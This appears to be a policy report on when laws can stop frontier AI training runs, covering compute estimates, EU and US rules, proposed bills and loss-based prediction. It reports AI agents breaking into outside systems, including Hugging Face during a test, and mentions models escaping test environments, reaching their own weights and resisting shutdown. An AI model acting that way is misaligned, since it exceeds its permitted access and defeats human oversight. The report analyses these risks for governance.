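# Timing and Reversibility in Compute Governance for Frontier AI Training

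## How a frontier model is trained and where rules can act

Compute governance is the attempt to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computing power that goes into it. "Compute" means both the hardware (specialised chips, with the buildings, power and networks that keep them working) and the amount of calculation it performs. Calculation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car travels. In that analogy, a chip's rating in FLOP per second is the car's speed. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, because these take the most compute to make.

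A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through a training run, the continuous computation from the first step to the final weights, rather than writing them by hand. The total FLOP used in the run is the model's training compute. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model, and running one copy (inference) takes far less hardware than training did. An order that takes effect before the weights exist can therefore prevent a capability from being created, while a later order has to deal with a model that people may already have used or copied.

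### Why compute is governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, all of which depend on human talent. Data and algorithms are information. Once a research paper is public, anyone can easily copy it, and removing the original from its website does little to stop that. A chip is a physical object with finite capacity, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user takes up. The paper derives from this difference four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs.

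Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they use so much power. A group of 20,000 H100s, the data-centre chips from the American company Nvidia that are the usual reference point, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists the largest site's capacity as about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, which is more than the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 megawatts.

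Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access, and quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and check their specifications. Finally, the supply chain is narrow, so a government that wants to control chips can start with a handful of firms. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the circuits, it depends on extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main chips for AI training, when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

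Detectability is the weakest of the four. Satellite photographs can show buildings but not which computations run inside them. Identifying those computations would require reports from the data centre's owner, which would somewhat reduce customers' privacy. A determined state might also hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Critics of a prominent proposal to license large-scale compute add that it would keep out competitors, centralise power and let established companies capture the regulator. Because of such concerns, Sastry and colleagues recommend compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

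Most law regulates products by their sale and use, but the paper gives two reasons to act earlier with AI models. First, one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so a regulator cannot expect to find every deployment. Second, some harms can spread beyond the deployment that caused them. For example, a single user could have a model design a pathogen and then pass the design on. The argument is strong for catastrophic misuse but much weaker for something like a biased hiring tool, where the law can correct the harm after it occurs.

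### From chips to a working cluster

Between the purchase of chips and the release of a model there are seven points at which a rule can take hold.

| Stage | What a rule can act on | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | Sales, exports, resale, location of chips | Chips, and no model |
| Building the cluster | Permits, power supply, reports by owners | A site that could train many models |
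| Pretraining | Advance notice, a cap on FLOP, an order to stop | Partly trained weights |
| Saving checkpoints | Tests at set intervals, custody of saved copies | Usable but unfinished models |
| Post-training | Further training, repeat tests | A pretrained model with broad abilities |
| Internal deployment | Security, monitoring, limits on staff use | Capable weights inside one company |
| Release | Terms of access, publication of weights, withdrawal | Capable weights in outside use, perhaps copied |

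Rules on chips are the most developed, and the main ones are American export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed them in January by moving certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November BIS tightened them. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold for "significant" at the equivalent of about 750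 H100s. Chips already in place abroad can also come under the control if the data centre begins to serve such customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The same rule removed the export-control category for model weights, which was part of a 2025 regulation that the government had never enforced. American export law therefore controls chips but has no dedicated category for the model weights they are used to produce. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. These measures all affect who may train a frontier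 model, but none limits what a company with lawful access to chips may train.

Chips become useful for frontier training once engineers connect thousands of them with fast networks into a cluster that works as one machine. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and outsiders can watch much of the work. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and reports that such an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Coverage is a bigger problem than precision. When Epoch AI introduced its open database, the 13 large American sites in it held only about 15% of the computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also cautions that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers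 can rent many of these machines remotely.

A rule at this stage can require owners to report their clusters, as a 2023 American executive order did until President Trump revoked it, or it can withhold permits and power. Such rules are blunt because the same cluster may train several models or none. Blocking a cluster also blocks inference, the running of finished models for users, which accounts for most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

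### Pretraining and the time left to stop it

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of data. Developers can estimate the number of computing operations (FLOP) before they begin. A rule can therefore require advance notice, set a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies), or order a particular run to stop. The rule must define which compute counts. Estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and later training, but the EU's AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

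How long does a regulator have once a run has begun? The length of a run follows from four quantities:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

A chip's peak speed is how fast it could compute if it never waited. For the H100, this is 989 × 10^12 (about 10^15) FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used for its training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training. Meta reached 38 to 43% on clusters of 8,192 and 16,384 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The rest is lost for reasons such as slow machines that hold up the others, uneven loads, pauses to save progress and chips that slow down when they overheat, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026).

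At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in legislation, therefore takes 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days, on that cluster. On 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days. To prevent completion, the point at which weights with a given capability exist, the regulator must learn of the run, decide that it is dangerous and make the developer obey within this time. After three weeks of the 29-day run, nearly three quarters of the computation is done.

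Utilisation changes the answer only modestly. *Deep Ignorance* recorded 56% on a small job with 128 H100s, and at that rate the 29 days would shrink to 21. The number of chips matters far more. A customer with 750 H100s, the level at which the November export rule starts to apply, would need more than ten years for the same run. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Even the 290-day run is therefore near the limit of what a developer would attempt. Epoch AI also thinks developers could, with engineering effort, add new chips during a run, so a regulator who counts the chips on the first day may have less time than the formula gives.

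By Epoch AI's figures, the largest site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and of about 760,000 in May 2026. At 40% utilisation, a run using the whole of the newer site would take less than four days to reach 10^26 FLOP and 38 days to reach 10^27. But developers have used their extra chips to train bigger models, and Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A regulator therefore has the most time to intervene in the very largest runs and the least in runs that only just cross a fixed threshold, so the useful time to act on the latter is before they start.

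Stopping a run also leaves the developer with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. *GneissWeb* (2025), a project on training data that worked with small models, used an automated system to save checkpoints at regular intervals and evaluate them while training continued. A regulator could use the same routine, testing the model at set intervals and stopping the run if it crosses a capability threshold, a tested level of ability above which a duty or ban applies. But a checkpoint is itself a working model, and a developer can resume training from it, so a stop order that doesn't cover checkpoints only pauses the run. If a regulator halts the 29-day run on day 25 and the company keeps the last checkpoint, the company needs only four more days of computing to finish.

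### After pretraining

A pretrained model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training then shapes the model and makes it more capable. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. This stage used to take a small fraction of the compute, but its share has grown. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Companies had found that further training of existing models gave comparable gains for much less money, although the article adds that effective post-training had since come to need more resources, so the difference in cost was shrinking.

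Completion is therefore gradual, and it comes at different times for different capabilities. The same model might write competent code when pretraining ends but manage long independent tasks only after months of reinforcement learning. A regulator who did not act before pretraining ended may still have time to prevent the second ability. By then, however, the expensive part of training is over. The developer holds weights that can serve as the starting point for many rounds of post-training, and the run-length formula, applied to pretraining alone, does not predict how soon the next round will add a dangerous capability.

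The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company that trained a model uses it before or without releasing it publicly. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover this period, even though the weights exist and employees may be using them. Sastry and colleagues argue that some risks could be more severe during internal deployment than after release, because without precautions the model could more easily access private code and data, including its own weights. Rules can still require security, monitoring and tests at this stage, or restrict who uses the model and for what.

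A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on computers it owns or rents and sell access, and a regulator can set conditions on that access or order the developer to end it. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, after which no single party can recall the copies. If someone steals weights the developer kept private, those copies can be similarly hard to recall.

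This sequence raises three questions. The first is whether anyone has the legal power to order a training run stopped, knows that the run is under way, and can cut off its chips. The second is when the order must come, since people may not know what the model can do until much of the training is over. The third is how much anyone can undo once capable weights exist. Undoing could mean withdrawal, which ends access to a model that its developer still holds; deletion, which erases every copy of the weights, including checkpoints and backups; or stopping copies that have left the developer's hands.

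## What current and proposed laws can stop, and at which stage

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States expressly allows a regulator to forbid a training run because the finished model might be dangerous. Regulators can demand information before and during training, and the EU can take a model off its market. The American government forced a company to suspend two finished models in June 2026, but it had to use export law. Several American proposals would extend such powers to training, but Congress has passed none of them.

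### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model carries such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider (the company that puts the model on the market) can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also classify models below this threshold as carrying systemic risk.

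Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP or of knowing that it will, whichever comes first. A company that plans a run of 10^26 FLOP knows before training starts that it will pass the threshold, so the notice can be due before training ends, or even before it begins. The same point about advance planning appears in Recital 112, in the Act's preamble.

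The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day. Without the second trigger, the deadline would count from that day and expire on day 17, with more than half of the computation done.

After notifying the Commission, the provider need not wait for a reply, and no article gives the Commission the power to halt the run. The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, under which it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

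Restriction, withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act all concern a model's availability in Europe. A company that withdrew a model there could continue training its successor in Texas. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Act applies to internal deployment.

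The Commission has threatened to use the strongest of these powers. In September, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' systems, a spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of such incidents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission now plans formal investigations, which may open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the answers.

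Bloomberg's sources think the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. That reading would extend the Act to some activity before release, but only after something had gone wrong and the Commission had heard about it. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, but OpenAI did not report one from May 2026 that involved RubyGems, a software library service. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers.

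The procedure for fines was still a draft in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. Periods that long are suited to punishing past breaches, but they don't help stop a training run that will finish next month.

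### American law in force

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to tell the federal government if they were training, or meant to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry. The order required companies to report but created no power to stop a training run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

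Trump's 2 June 2026 order on advanced AI security directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

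The binding American rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. The law covers developers that have started such a run, so its duties can begin before the run is complete. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of the risks they have found in their internal use of their models. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law does not limit what a developer may train if it files these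 documents on time.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same pattern and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the law's only power to stop anything. Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in early 2026. Anthropic supported all three laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, classes them as transparency legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

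The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The government has nevertheless used export law once to stop access to frontier models. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export restrictions and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the models' hacking abilities had led the Commerce Department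 to fall back "awkwardly" on an export statute. The episode shows that the government can act within days when it wants to. But it acted on finished models, and export law is poorly suited to stopping a training run inside the United States.

No US statute explicitly gives any authority the power to forbid a frontier training run today. A president might try to use an emergency law, as Biden did to obtain reports, but a ban would claim far more power than a reporting requirement. A court could in principle issue an injunction, and a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX asks for an end to AI development, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Otherwise, the government has only indirect controls on chips, sites and electricity.

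### The shutdown duty that California vetoed

California nearly enacted a law that dealt with training directly. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting such a run, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative of the model that the developer controlled. Operators of computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off the resources a customer was using. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything beyond training and evaluating it. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

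SB 1047 required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies of a model "that the developer controlled". Unmodified copies of the weights counted as derivatives, so the duty covered the developer's own copies wherever it ran them, but not copies that strangers had downloaded. A copy fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a new covered model, while one fine-tuned with less remained a derivative. This divided responsibility sensibly, but the shutdown duty was of very little use once a developer had published the weights.

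Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a test based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The first is a reasonable objection to every law in this section. The second depends on the assumption that the danger lies in deployment, which supporters of early limits deny.

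### Amodei's proposals

Amodei published two proposals for federal law in 2026, and the second would apply much earlier in a model's life than the first. His June essay proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Amodei thought it was right for the moment. He wrote that tougher rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than airplanes, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence.

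In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for a suspension. The draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported, citing Politico.

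The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and set out five principles for legislation, two of which concern the start of training. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally. The government could block commercial releases and also "internal frontier training/deployments" that presented an unacceptable risk to the public, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

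The other three principles are embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a general link between capability and safety. The evaluators would be outsiders with roughly an employee's access to a company's safety work. The limit on self-improvement could include a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. Under the last principle, the government could prevent a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

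Amodei wants a power to refuse particular runs, not a pause, which he still considers "both infeasible and undesirable". The legal test has also changed since October, from an imminent risk to an unacceptable one, and that matters as much as the word "training". A model three weeks into pretraining has no users and is not about to hurt anyone, so a regulator who must show imminent harm will seldom be able to at that point, even with good reasons to expect a dangerous result.

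### Bills before Congress

The same difficulty affects the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the most prominent bipartisan bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It uses the 10^26 threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment, but only after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could legally stop a training run, but the Secretary could most easily justify one after a checkpoint had shown a dangerous ability, or when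 training itself was causing harm, for instance because the model had escaped its test environment. At the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would instead let the government ask a court to halt development, internal deployment or outside use if other safeguards had failed to prevent serious threats. It covers any developer that has started training a model above 10^26 FLOP, whereas a rule limited to finished models would apply too late to stop training. A judge is a better check on arbitrary power than a cabinet secretary, but probably a slower one, and a developer could complete a good part of a 29-day run before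 the judge rules.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is about systems already in use. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers the system to others, only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A newly released model could not meet that revenue test. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes structured testing. Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing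 AI models. The bill would probably not have covered that breach, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Other bills would apply at release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would let developers deploy models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if they took part in a federal testing programme and provided code and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The American AI Security Act, from November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

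The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar default in another framework, under which the federal evaluator could not block a release at all and developers could release a model if the evaluator ran out of time. The strength of such a requirement depends on whether the agency has enough staff to finish its evaluations. Barring release until the evaluation is finished would prevent an understaffed agency from letting unevaluated models through, but it would also let that agency hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

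The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed and would ban the release of superintelligence. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Sanders has also proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops such a system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The pause would apply regardless of what a particular run was likely to produce, so nobody would have to prove that the run was dangerous.

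| Stage | Law in force | Proposed powers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | AI Act: notice once the provider knows a run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Amodei (November): risk assessment and a power to refuse; Sanders and Casar: a general pause |
| During training | SB 53: published risk plan and incident reports, with no power to stop | FRONTIER Act: emergency order; ARI: court order |
| Internal deployment | SB 53: summaries of internal risk | FRONTIER Act, ARI and Amodei (November): a power to halt it |
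| Release | AI Act: restriction of access to the EU market | Hawley and Blumenthal: federal testing; American AI Security Act: NSA review; Amodei (June): a power to block |
| After release | AI Act: withdrawal, recall and fines; US export law, as in June 2026 | Kill Switch Act: shutdown order; Anthropic's draft: suspension by a judge |

### Objections to stronger powers

Critics make two opposing charges of regulatory capture. The first is that a leading company wants strict rules to lock in its position, an accusation Axios expected Amodei's June essay to provoke. The thresholds weaken this charge, because a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP and adds its heaviest duties at $500 million in revenue exempts most possible challengers. The second is that the company actually wants weak rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the November essay very good but noted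 that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was its own October draft, which contained few of the essay's ideas and would have overridden some state laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes his post: "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions." The October text supports his criticism, but it will be much weaker if Anthropic now backs a bill that includes the November powers.

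The duties might not change anything inside a company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy at thezvi, supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy.

Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can accept domestic limits if it also blocks exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cuts off remote access to data centres and protects its model weights. His argument depends on how well those controls work. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had shipped by then.

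The first legal objection is that an official who can stop a run could abuse that power to punish a company the president dislikes. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its models in June. Amodei's essays therefore ask for protection against favouritism, and ARI and the October draft both involve the courts. Developers might also invoke the First Amendment, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects computer source code as speech. That argument looks stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against a limit on the computation that produces them, but the courts have settled neither point.

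Federal and state governments also disagree about who should make the rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but Trahan now wants to allow more protective state laws. The White House helped stop a Utah transparency bill with a 10^26 threshold by calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

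Democrats take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

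Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail even if it has majority support, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies would then carry on as before, with official approval. If Westover and Sheffield are right, a power to block individual training runs would be of little use, however early it applied, and only a general limit like the one Sanders and Casar propose would work.

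## Whether a dangerous capability can be foreseen before training ends

Whether Westover and Sheffield are right depends on what a regulator can learn from three kinds of evidence before training ends. Before the run begins, a developer can report the compute it plans to use. During pretraining, it can measure the prediction loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text. Tests of what the model can do must wait for a checkpoint worth testing. Later evidence bears more directly on danger but leaves less time to act on it.

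### Planned compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a company about to commit tens of thousands of chips to a training run has a strong incentive to estimate the run's compute accurately. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer who evades a compute threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

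The figure is a much weaker guide to danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of three correlations: more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of them is perfect, and the last depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. They therefore want to use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve notification and testing. The test results would then determine what the developer must do. EU law already takes this approach to online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, even though its number of users doesn't prove that it does harm.

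*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Aya 23 8B, a language model, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters (weights). On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best small model. Hooker attributes these results to better data and training methods. She also notes that no policy had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 as the threshold. She would replace the fixed number with a threshold that moves with each year's models and an index that combines several measures of performance.

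Her examples measure models by their number of parameters, but the laws use the number of training operations, which also depends on how much data the model sees. They also compare older models with newer ones, which mostly shows that methods improve and that the limit must be revised regularly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is better evidence for her view. It had a very large pretraining run, yet Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

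A model's capabilities also depend on the compute used after training. A model trained below a threshold may match models trained above it if the user lets it compute for longer on each problem, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy until government agencies can evaluate models well. This is a good defence of using thresholds as a filter, such as to decide who must register, because a mistake there means only some paperwork for a company. It doesn't extend to ordering a company to stop training, because a mistake could make the company lose the whole run. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, cruder measures should carry milder duties, and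 stricter duties need higher thresholds. Planned compute can therefore justify inspecting a run, but it could justify forbidding one only at a very high limit.

### Prediction loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, a developer takes text that it kept out of training, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

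log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the score, and it gives the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to about 2.7 tokens, and one of 0.76 to about 2.1.

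The best argument for watching loss comes from experiments that tracked it alongside test results. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports later work in which this held across different designs and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), as long as the training data stayed the same.

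Loss therefore reflects improvements in method that a count of FLOP misses. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, gave this as a reason to prefer loss to compute. In a comment quoted at thezvi, the employee said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

But knowing a model's loss isn't enough to predict which abilities will come with it. On four of the question sets, which covered examinations and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, Du and colleagues found that models guessed at random until their loss fell below about 2.2. (That number isn't comparable with OpenAI's scores, because the text and the tokenizer differ.) The jump was still there when they checked two of the examination sets with measures that give credit for partial confidence in the right answer, although some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing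 marking. Someone who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 would have had no reason to expect the improvement.

Surprises like this are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that performance followed loss smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, it improved suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, was noisy or showed no trend. Their data came from two research projects, so the proportion may differ for frontier models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of this kind as a challenge.

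### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use log-perplexity to agree on limits to development. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's scores, which AI developers usually keep secret. OpenAI measures these scores on a fixed snapshot of its internal code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times.

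| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
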